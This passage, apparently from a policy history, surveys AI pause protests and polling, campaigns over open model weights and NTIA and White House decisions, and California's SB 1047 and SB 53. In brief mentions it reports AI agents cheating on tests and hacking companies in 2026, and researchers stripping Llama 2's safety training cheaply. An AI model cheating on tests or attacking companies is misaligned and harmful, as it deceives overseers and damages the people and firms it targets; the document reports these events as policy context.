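This is the only one of the three demands that would directly stop companies from selling models they have already trained, and it would be the hardest to satisfy. The fifth condition, for example, concerns how hospitals and banks use AI, so even a developer with a perfectly safe model would have to wait for governments to regulate other people's use of it.

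### From two protesters to a thousand

Street protests began small. Joep Meindertsma, an engineer in Utrecht, founded PauseAI in 2023, and the group grew to chapters in 15 countries, according to the Indian science magazine Shaastra. Two people attended its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office. One of them, Joseph Miller, now directs PauseAI UK and described the protest to Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*.

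Stop AI, a smaller group in San Francisco, wanted a permanent ban and used civil disobedience. In 2024 and 2025, police arrested several members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Guido Reichstadter, one of its organisers, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 2 September 2025 and continued for about a month. A few days after he started, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, stopped eating outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi gave up after a week for medical reasons and Sheremet after just over two weeks.

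Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop its work. Trazzi asked only for a public statement from Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, that his company would halt frontier development if the others did too. Google DeepMind told reporters that safety had always been a priority, and neither company changed its plans.

Four months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, a journalist asked Hassabis about such a pause, and he said he would support one if everyone else did. PauseAI counted this as a win on its page for a later march. Stop The AI Race, the group behind the San Francisco marches, pointed out that his answer was what the London protesters had asked for. It also reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said at Davos that he and Hassabis could "figure something out" if they were the only two developers.

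Campaigners then put the same demand to every leading company. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, by the organisers' count (PauseAI, 2026). Some were worried about extinction, while others cared more about jobs, art or democracy (Transformer, *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*). In San Francisco, dozens of people protested on 21 March (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). On 11 July, hundreds walked from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*).

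The narrow demand attracted some people who would have avoided a general protest against AI. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), the novelist Robin Sloan explains that he joined the July march because he admired its single, conditional request.

Public interest rose sharply in September 2026, after news that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked companies. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Attendance at protests grew much less. On 17 September, Torrez counted about two dozen people at a rally outside a technology conference in San Francisco (*'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists had founded an organisation, Irreplaceable, in August, and on 20 October it held walkouts across 50 US cities and college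 campuses. Only about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office that day, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

Mills (2026) reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November, and that Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds through London on 5 December. The movement has grown a lot since it started with two people on a pavement, but these turnouts are still small given its claim to speak for most of the public.

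### What polls measure

Most Americans favour caution about advanced AI in polls. The Future of Life Institute released a survey of 2,000 US adults with its 2025 statement. *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) reproduces the findings, which show that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed at least until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of "fast, unregulated development". Tegmark claimed from this that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, because the 95% included people who were unsure and people who wanted the same technology with more rules.

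The institute polled again on 19 and 20 February 2026, this time asking 1,004 likely voters to choose between opposing statements. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reported that more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI. The institute put conditional support for prohibiting superintelligence at 69% on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles it supports. A sample of that size has a random error of about three percentage points either way, but the wording may affect the results more. A campaign group that writes both statements can make the one it dislikes sound reckless, and respondents who agree with parts of each still have to pick one.

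Pollsters with less at stake have found similar caution. In 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Keeping such rules is a much milder proposal than a halt. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, asked about a pause in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023) and found 51% of US adults in favour and 25% against.

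Other poll answers show why such majorities have not troubled politicians much. Rethink Priorities also estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Many people who fear AI in general like particular uses of it. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. But 74% supported using AI to forecast the weather and 66% to develop medicines, and 73% would let it help at least a little with everyday tasks.

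All these surveys predate the hacking incidents of summer 2026, so they may understate how strongly people now feel. They do suggest that a majority can approve of a pause without ranking it above the issues that decide votes, such as prices and health care.

### The November 2026 elections

The AI industry prepared for the elections earlier than its critics. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political groups that wanted one national set of light rules instead of separate state laws. The network started with more than $100 million in commitments and, by its own account, raised $125 million in 2025. Meta created its own political groups for state elections.

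Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored a safety law for frontier models and was running for Congress. The network's early adverts attacked him over his former employer Palantir's work for immigration enforcement and hardly mentioned AI regulation. Its strategists evidently did not expect Democratic voters to turn against a candidate for wanting to regulate AI.

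Some company money supported AI safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic, a frontier developer, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour such safeguards, but the company was not asking for the immediate moratorium that protesters wanted. The Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar publicity campaign for regulation the same month.

*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that Democrats won back control of Congress in November and stressed the need to regulate AI. The election gave supporters of regulation more power in Congress, but it did not commit the winners to a halt. It was also weak evidence that voters wanted one, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and voters had many other reasons to be dissatisfied. President Trump, who can veto new laws, had become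 more open to safeguards but still favoured rapid development to stay ahead of China.

### What research on protest suggests

Studies of other movements suggest that even modest protests can have political effects. These effects are hard to measure because protests tend to be largest where a cause is already popular. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) addressed this problem by comparing places where it rained on the day of a protest with places where it stayed dry. On 15 April 2009, supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States. Rain reduced attendance but had nothing to do with local opinion. Where the day was dry, the movement later grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in 2010 and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester was associated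 with well over one additional Republican vote.

Protesters' tactics also affect how the public responds. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s. White voters who lived near nonviolent protests became more likely to vote Democratic, especially when police or hostile crowds had attacked the protesters. When protesters used violence, newspapers wrote more about disorder. Wasow estimated that violent protests moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968.

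Experiments on disruptive tactics short of large-scale violence have found more mixed effects. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff described protests to participants and found that blocking traffic or damaging property attracted attention but reduced support for the protesters. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 people on animal rights and climate change, and found that when one group used radical tactics, a moderate group in the same movement seemed more reasonable and gained support.

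The same thing seems to have happened outside the laboratory, though on a small scale. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil blocked London's main ring road in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Support for climate policies did not change noticeably.

None of this research concerned AI, and the comparison is imperfect because technology executives do not face voters, unlike the members of Congress whom the Tea Party could punish at the next election. If the findings do apply to AI, Stop AI's blockades may have made PauseAI look moderate, while a violent act would probably hurt both groups. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay indoors after learning that a person formerly associated with Stop AI might want to hurt them.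 Stop AI had already broken with the person and repeated its commitment to nonviolence.

### Objections to a halt

Urs Gasser, a professor of public policy, told the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) that nobody could enforce the institute's moratorium worldwide or write the rules it wanted within six months. The institute replied that only a handful of companies could train such models, and that governments could monitor large concentrations of computing power. PauseAI has since called for a treaty under which independent auditors would check both companies and countries. In July 2026, when AI company employees asked for a slowdown that outsiders could verify, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts saw nuclear arms control as a model.

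Monitoring computing power would work well at first, because frontier training needs many specialised chips, but a fixed limit weakens as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model needs four times as much computing as the law allows, and each year developers learn to get the same result with half as much. After two years, anyone could train that model legally. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more ordinary research under their control.

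Many opponents of a halt worry more about countries that never agree to one, above all China, than about cheating. The institute answered in 2023 that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. The first argument does not help the later campaigns, because a halt without an end date would give rivals as long as they needed. The 2026 marchers therefore asked each chief executive to stop only if all the others did.

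A company that promises to pause only if its rivals do will not lose ground by keeping its promise. The condition also makes the promise easy to give, because an executive who expects at least one rival to refuse can agree in public and change nothing. Trazzi told Campbell that campaigners could enforce a pause once everyone had agreed to the condition, but a single refusal releases the other companies. The promises may still be useful, because executives who have made them will find it harder to reject a treaty.

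Critics also question whom the campaigners represent. The Future of Life Institute has received large gifts from a few technology billionaires, including $10 million from Musk in 2015 and a much larger donation of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, in 2021. Musk started an AI company four months after signing the letter, which encouraged suspicion that he had wanted rivals to slow down. Reid Hoffman, an investor and a founder of an AI company, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with developers (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023).

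The institute replied that its staff had written the letter with outside experts, that other signatories had no part in drafting it, and that it did not expect them all to agree with every word. It has also pointed to the political range of its supporters. Better evidence of independent concern comes from groups that have no wish to help technology billionaires. In Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group's director, Evan Greer, dismissed company leaders as self-interested but still called for strict regulation. Wealthy donors can explain why one institute is so prominent, but not why unions, free-expression groups and climate activists later reached similar conclusions.

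### How much the campaigns changed

No company paused training because of the 2023 letter. OpenAI was not training GPT-5 that spring, but Altman did not attribute that to the letter, and the company resumed work on more advanced models when it was ready.

The 2026 campaign is harder to judge. On 12 September Amodei called on companies to coordinate a slowdown, and Musk and Altman publicly supported him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). That was close to what marchers had demanded outside their offices in July. However, AI agents had recently attacked real companies, and AI companies' own employees had asked for a slowdown. PauseAI UK gained most of its new supporters from the same news, so the incidents probably drove both the movement's growth and the executives' change of tone. Hassabis's answer at Davos is more closely tied to the hunger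 strike, since it matched Trazzi's request almost exactly, but he was answering a journalist and did not delay a model.

Campaigners had more success with governments, though they got oversight instead of a halt. Members of the European Parliament cited the 2023 letter, which is good evidence that it helped put advanced AI on the political agenda. Biden's order is weaker evidence, because ChatGPT had already alarmed officials. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. State legislators named a different cause for their concern. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued on 3 September, said that reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies had made protecting the public more urgent. At the United Nations later that month, world leaders called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) welcomed this but said that the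 situation required practical solutions. No government had imposed the moratorium by early December.

The letter's effect on public debate is the most plausible of its effects, but also the hardest to separate from the effect of AI itself. Pew found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The letter appeared during that period, but so did GPT-4, and tens of millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time. The share was still about half in 2025. The letter probably added a specific proposal to the debate. Before March 2023, hardly any politician had needed an opinion on whether companies should stop training larger models, and by September 2026 the heads of three leading companies were publicly discussing how to slow down.

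## Campaigns for open model weights, 2024 to 2026

Supporters of open weights mostly wanted governments not to introduce restrictions, whereas the people who marched on AI companies wanted to stop something already under way. Companies and volunteers such as EleutherAI were already publishing weights, and no US law prevented this, so the campaigners would succeed if governments did nothing. This makes their influence hard to measure, because a government that leaves open models alone may have listened to them or may never have intended to act.

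### The letter of March 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public on powerful models with published weights and to recommend a policy. The department gave the job to its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The consultation covered general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons. Campaigners also worried about export controls, because a senior Commerce official had said in December 2023 that his team was discussing how to treat large language models.

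On 25 March 2024, 23 organisations and 24 academics sent the Commerce Secretary a joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, organised it with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group (Mozilla, 2024). The signatories included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the National Fair Housing Alliance and EleutherAI. Fight for the Future, which later called for strict regulation of AI companies, also signed, as did Percy Liang, who had co-written the letter against GPT-4chan.

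The signatories wanted the government to preserve the benefits of open models, restrict them only on clear evidence of added risk, and address any such risk with narrow measures. They thought that enforcing civil rights and trade law against particular harms would work better than controlling the weights. They wrote that broad export controls on encryption had once held back online commerce, and that courts had treated encryption code as protected speech. Creative Commons' *CC Joins Civil Society Letter Urging U.S. to Support Openness and Transparency* (2024) quoted their admission that openness could make some risks worse.

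Most of these groups did not sell AI models, but some signatories had ties to industry. The Chamber of Progress is a coalition funded by technology companies. Joelle Pineau, who signed as an academic at McGill University, also led AI research at Meta, the largest American publisher of open weights.

### Marginal risk

The letter's central idea was marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models and older technology. Sayash Kapoor, Liang and other researchers had described this idea in a paper the month before. For example, if somebody warned that an open image generator would help propagandists, the signatories would ask how much it would add to what propagandists can already do with Photoshop and publicly available closed generators.

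Suppose 100 amateurs try to write a working computer virus. With search engines and hosted chatbots, 10 succeed. After a company publishes a new model's weights, 12 succeed. The marginal risk is the two extra successes, and a regulator who blamed the model for all 12 would overstate its danger by a factor of six.

The method works less well for a series of releases. If the next model raises the number to 14 and the one after that to 16, each adds only two, but at that rate 30 of the 100 amateurs succeed after ten releases. NTIA's version of the test has this problem because it compares future open models with those already published. The agency did warn that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another, but a regulator who considers only the increase from each new model could approve all ten.

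### What the agency took from the campaigners

NTIA received 332 comments and published its conclusions on 30 July 2024. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, because NTIA had found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that officials gather evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the marginal risks came to substantially outweigh the marginal benefits.

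Much of this resembles what the campaigners had requested four months earlier.

| The letter, March 2024 | NTIA, July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Judge open models by their marginal risk | Used marginal risks and benefits as the basis of its analysis |
| Do not rely on computing power alone to measure danger | Proposed monitoring several signs, including results on particular tasks |
| Avoid broad restrictions such as export controls | Advised against restrictions for now, but kept them as an option |
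| Deal with specific harms through specific laws | Agreed that the best remedies often lie outside the model |
| Fund research into open approaches | Recommended research and possible subsidies |

The main difference was over future restrictions. NTIA included a sample decision table for weapons, based on how much expertise a person would need, even with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a master's degree could build the weapon using unregulated supplies, officials should consider restricting that class of models or the supplies. If it still took a doctorate and a heavily regulated supplier, they should do nothing. The campaigners had objected to broad restrictions, so they could accept a table like this, but a later government could use it to justify limits.

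New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024) welcomed the result on behalf of its Open Technology Institute, which had signed the letter. NTIA (2024) announced the recommendations as "embracing openness", which was more favorable than its finding that nobody could yet tell whether the risks or the benefits were greater.

The report cites the letter only at the end of a long note on who supported the marginal-risk test. The same note quotes Meta, Microsoft, GitHub, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which was more worried than most about biological weapons. With such varied support, the test would probably have reached the agency without the letter, although several of the letter's signatories had helped develop the test.

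After that, the government did not restrict open weights. A January 2025 Commerce Department rule put export controls on some model weights but exempted published ones. According to the forum essay *The Open Weight Paradox*, the Trump administration began withdrawing the rule that May. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged open models.

### Protests against Meta's releases

The opposing campaign concentrated on Meta. The company had given the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, but they leaked online in March 2023. In July it published Llama 2 for anyone to download. On 29 September 2023, a small group protested outside Meta's San Francisco office against what they called "irreversible proliferation". Their organiser, Holly Elmore, later led PauseAI's American branch. The protesters wanted Meta to stop publishing weights and keep its models under its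 control.

NTIA later accepted that a release is irreversible. It also cited a study in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 without making the model worse at other tasks. Users can also bypass the safeguards on closed models, but the company that hosts a model can watch for this and respond.

The Johns Hopkins centre told NTIA that less than a month after scientists published Evo, a model that works with genetic sequences, somebody had trained it further on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The centre concluded that leaving a dangerous ability out of an open model is not enough, because others can add it. Even so, it wanted the government to prepare export controls rather than impose them at once. This was close to what NTIA recommended and much milder than what the protesters wanted.

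Meta continued to release open-weight models. It published Llama 3.1, with up to 405 billion parameters, a week before NTIA's report, and Llama 4 in April 2025. Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of Llama 4 against Meta's safety framework. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open. He did not credit the protesters, and Meta had a commercial reason to keep its best work private, because it was spending heavily to catch up with its rivals.

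Protesters had little influence over Meta because the company did not need their approval and many outside researchers were grateful for its models. In 2024, supporters of open models also campaigned against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

### Kimi K3 and the letter of July 2026

By late 2025, some supporters of open weights were more worried about the weakness of American open models than about American restrictions. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, observed that the United States and China each had about 20 laboratories releasing good models. However, many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences.

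On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for programming web interfaces, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). But *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures of the model placed it within one generation of the American frontier. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

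American officials were already discussing what to do about Chinese models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban Chinese AI Models* lists the ideas in circulation, including an emergency declaration to restrict commercial dealings, a ban on government use and warning letters from intelligence agencies. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the US government seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List, which limits American exports to them. He reported that the Chinese government was also apparently considering limiting exports of its AI.

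On 24 July a group of companies and organisations published an open letter to American policymakers. The letter (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026) asked them to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to invest in computing power and shared datasets. The signatories accepted that nobody can control weights after publication, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed systems would leave the country with a few points of failure. They also defended distillation (training one model on another's answers), which American officials were accusing Chinese companies of using to copy Claude.

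The letter does not mention China or Moonshot (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open weight AI models after Kimi*). TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta* found it vague enough to support several readings. The vagueness probably helped, because a company could sign without defending a Chinese rival, and the wording still covered any restriction that might reach American models.

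### Who signed

Twenty-five companies and groups signed at first. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing, and that these sellers of closed models would gain most from a crackdown. Within a day OpenAI had joined, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories. Google, Amazon and SpaceX signed later, and the total had passed 270 by 3 August.

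| Signatories | Examples | Interest in open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of chips and computers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | Customers who run their own models buy hardware |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Microsoft, Amazon, Hugging Face | They can host models that other companies developed |
| Developers of open models | Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Restrictions would hit their own products |
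| Developers best known for closed models | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX | Mixed, since open models also compete with theirs |
| Businesses that use AI | Uber, Spotify, Zoom | Cheaper models and a choice of suppliers |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | They fund start-ups that build on open models |
| Nonprofits | Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, EleutherAI | Open software and research, though some depend on company money |

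Anthropic was the only leading American developer that stayed out. Three days later it replied with its own statement, quoted in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He worried about biological attacks, cyberattacks and authoritarian governments overtaking the United States, and he wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Anthropic sells closed models that competitors were trying to copy, so it had as much commercial interest in its position as Nvidia had in the opposite one.

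The July letter came mainly from companies, so calling it a civil society campaign would be misleading. Microsoft "shepherded" it, in Willison's word, and company leaders represented nearly all the signatories. The few nonprofits that signed were not all independent of the other signatories. The Linux Foundation is legally a trade association whose members include many of the companies that signed, and Mozilla gets most of its income from Google, which pays to be a search engine in Firefox.

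Mozilla already held this view in 2024. It and EleutherAI were the only organisations to sign both letters. The civil rights, library and consumer groups that signed in 2024 did not sign the second letter, but that does not mean they had changed their minds, because Microsoft may never have asked them. The 2024 signatories had written about checking AI systems for discrimination and about communities that large companies ignore. Those concerns had largely disappeared from the 2026 letter, which was mostly about competition, customers and American leadership.

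### What governments decided

On 4 August, 11 days after the letter, the White House showed leading AI companies its plan for testing new models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan exempted American open-weight models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), it covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and submitting even those would be voluntary. An open model might still face review later if its abilities improved sharply.

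The exemption is odd because testing before release matters more for open models. A government that tests a closed model too late can still ask the company to withdraw it, but testing an open model is useful mainly before publication. The White House did not publicly explain the exemption, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to release the framework.

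Supporters of open weights had more success at avoiding restrictions than at winning help. Later in August the White House named 15 technologies critical to national security but did not include open-weight AI, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026).

By mid-October the administration had not put Chinese model developers on the Entity List over distillation, though Uren had expected it to. Zhou (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026) described narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases. Anthropic meanwhile changed its service to make Claude harder to copy. Khawam (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026) gave a practical reason for government restraint: export controls work only at points the government can still control. In November a full ban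 was still hypothetical, and Meyers (*Where the Weight Lies*, 2026) asked whether anyone could implement one.

China's leaders were also torn between promoting open models and controlling them. The day after Kimi K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "encourage open-source" but warned about how fast AI was advancing. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that open models help China withstand American limits on chips and spread its technical standards abroad. It adds that Beijing may still introduce different rules for different levels of risk.

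### Concentrated power against irreversible misuse

The strongest argument that supporters of open weights make is about power. A company that keeps its weights private can raise its prices, withdraw a model or decide who may study it. A fair-housing group that has the weights can test, without the company's permission, whether a model treats loan applicants unequally, and can repeat the test on exactly the same model a year later.

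Opponents can answer that a government could require companies to give auditors access without letting everyone download the model. This would solve part of the problem, but a company or government choosing the auditors might pick lenient ones. Publishing weights also spreads power less than it seems to, because few people can afford to train or run the largest models. NTIA expected open weights to help smaller companies that build products on them, but not necessarily to change competition among developers of the most advanced models. It added that if everyone adopted the same open model, they would all share its faults. Sharma sees a similar danger in Chinese models, whose makers give the weights away and sell related services.

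The case against open weights rests on the fact that a release cannot be undone. NTIA conceded that evidence of danger might arrive only after developers had built or released a model, and a rule that requires such evidence would then come too late. The 2024 signatories wanted clear evidence of marginal risk, which tests can sometimes provide before a release. The companies that signed the 2026 letter went further and asked for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which may have to occur before anyone can demonstrate them.

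Supporters reply that delay also does harm, since defenders lose time, and that one country's restraint achieves little if another country publishes a similar model. In 2024 they could also cite NTIA's finding that no model, open or closed, gave more help with biological or chemical weapons than the internet did. This part of their case has weakened with newer models such as GLM-5.3 and Mythos, whose hacking abilities worried even their developers. Restricting a closed model also increases the marginal risk of an open one. When anyone could buy access to the best closed models, an equally capable open model added little except freedom from safeguards. If the public cannot use Mythos at all, an open model that matched it would add far more.

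### Release according to tested risk

Each side is therefore most convincing about different models. Few people fear a small model that summarises documents, and few would want every forum user to have one that can take over a power grid. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes deciding case by case. Independent experts would test a model against specific threats, such as attacks on infrastructure, and the results would determine how widely the developer could share it:

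- Anyone could download a model that stayed below the risk thresholds.
- Only vetted researchers could download a model that crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already check their users in this way.
- Other researchers could experiment with such a model in a closed environment, without receiving the weights.
- Nobody outside could have a model for which no form of access was safe enough.

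In a separate essay, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan calls each new open release without such a system "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". The description is too strong for the many open models that nobody considers dangerous, but it fits a frontier model whose developer has published no safety tests.

The proposal leaves several problems unsolved. There are no agreed thresholds, and tests can miss abilities that users add later, as happened with Evo. Vetted researchers can leak weights, as in the case of the first LLaMA. Above all, the system needs most developers to take part. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic warned in 2025 that its Opus 4 model might help people make weapons, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on general tests. Those tests do not measure help with weapons, so the two models may not have been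 equally dangerous, but there was no common standard for comparing their risks.

Some developers have voluntarily adopted parts of the idea, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. OpenAI delayed an open model in July 2025 to run more safety tests and released it in August. The European Union's AI Act includes a simple legal version of the idea, which exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risks.

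### Who can claim the credit

The 2024 campaigners got most of what they wanted, and the policy lasted through a change of president. They had some influence on NTIA's reasoning, since they included the researchers who developed the idea of marginal risk and the agency cited the campaigners' letter. It is much less clear that they changed the outcome, because NTIA had not proposed any restriction that it then dropped, large companies made the same arguments, and there was little evidence of serious harm. The letter probably made the recommendation easier to defend, because the agency could show that civil rights groups as well as Meta had asked for it.

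The July 2026 letter came shortly before the White House exempted American open models, but there is little evidence beyond the timing that it influenced the decision. The administration had already encouraged such models for a year, and it gave no public reason for the exemption. Talk of restrictions had also mostly concerned Chinese models, which the exemption did not cover. If the letter did have an influence, Microsoft, Nvidia and the other companies deserve most of the credit, and civil society hardly any.

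The protesters at Meta had no identifiable effect on any release, but their argument gained some acceptance. NTIA accepted in 2024 that a release is irreversible, and even Microsoft and Nvidia conceded in 2026 that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

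## California: two safety bills and a lawsuit to stop new models

A law or a court order could make Meta keep its weights private, which protesters could not do. Campaigners have sought both in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. In 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53. In November 2026 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco judge to stop five companies from building more capable models.

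### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three nonprofits sponsored it, which in California usually means they helped write the bill and find support for it. They were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI; and Economic Security California Action, which works on inequality and corporate power.

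The version the legislature passed in August 2024 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As far as outsiders knew, no model on sale at the time had used that much computation, so the bill targeted the next generation. Before training such a model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy the developer controlled, and write a safety protocol.

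Under the rule that mattered most for release decisions, the developer had to test a trained model to see whether it could cause "critical harm" or significantly help somebody else cause it. The developer could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harm included mass casualties from biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks on essential infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

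From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident and would have been barred from punishing employees who warned the authorities. A first violation could have brought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and later violations up to 30%.

### Opposition, amendments and the veto

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed the bill. So did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and several other California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that the federal government should deal with threats to national security, and that a state law could drive engineers and companies out of California. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, thought the bill would discourage developers from publishing open weights, because they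 might be held responsible for how other people used the weights.

Supporters of the bill included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. Elon Musk also backed it, although it would have covered his own company. Supporters answered that the bill applied only to companies able to spend $100 million on one model, and that any business can already face a negligence claim if it carelessly causes a disaster.

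Companies changed the bill considerably before it reached the governor. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support it if Wiener amended it. The company objected mainly to fines for poor precautions that had not yet hurt anybody. In August Wiener accepted much of what Anthropic had asked for. The attorney general could now seek fines only after harm or an imminent threat, though a judge could still order a company to stop a dangerous practice. Wiener also dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalty for lying to the state about safety. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it.

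The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it could give the public a "false sense of security", because it covered only the largest and most expensive models while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's strict rules applied whether or not a company used its model for anything risky.

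SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, makes his complaint about size less convincing. It has the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it is no better at covering small, dangerous models. Newsom probably objected more to how much SB 1047 required than to its focus on large models.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

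When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise the state on frontier AI. Li co-led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025 and expanded it in July, after the group published its report. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

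| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Safety rules | Written protocol, with a duty to take reasonable care | Published framework that the company must follow |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down its copies | No such duty |
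| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

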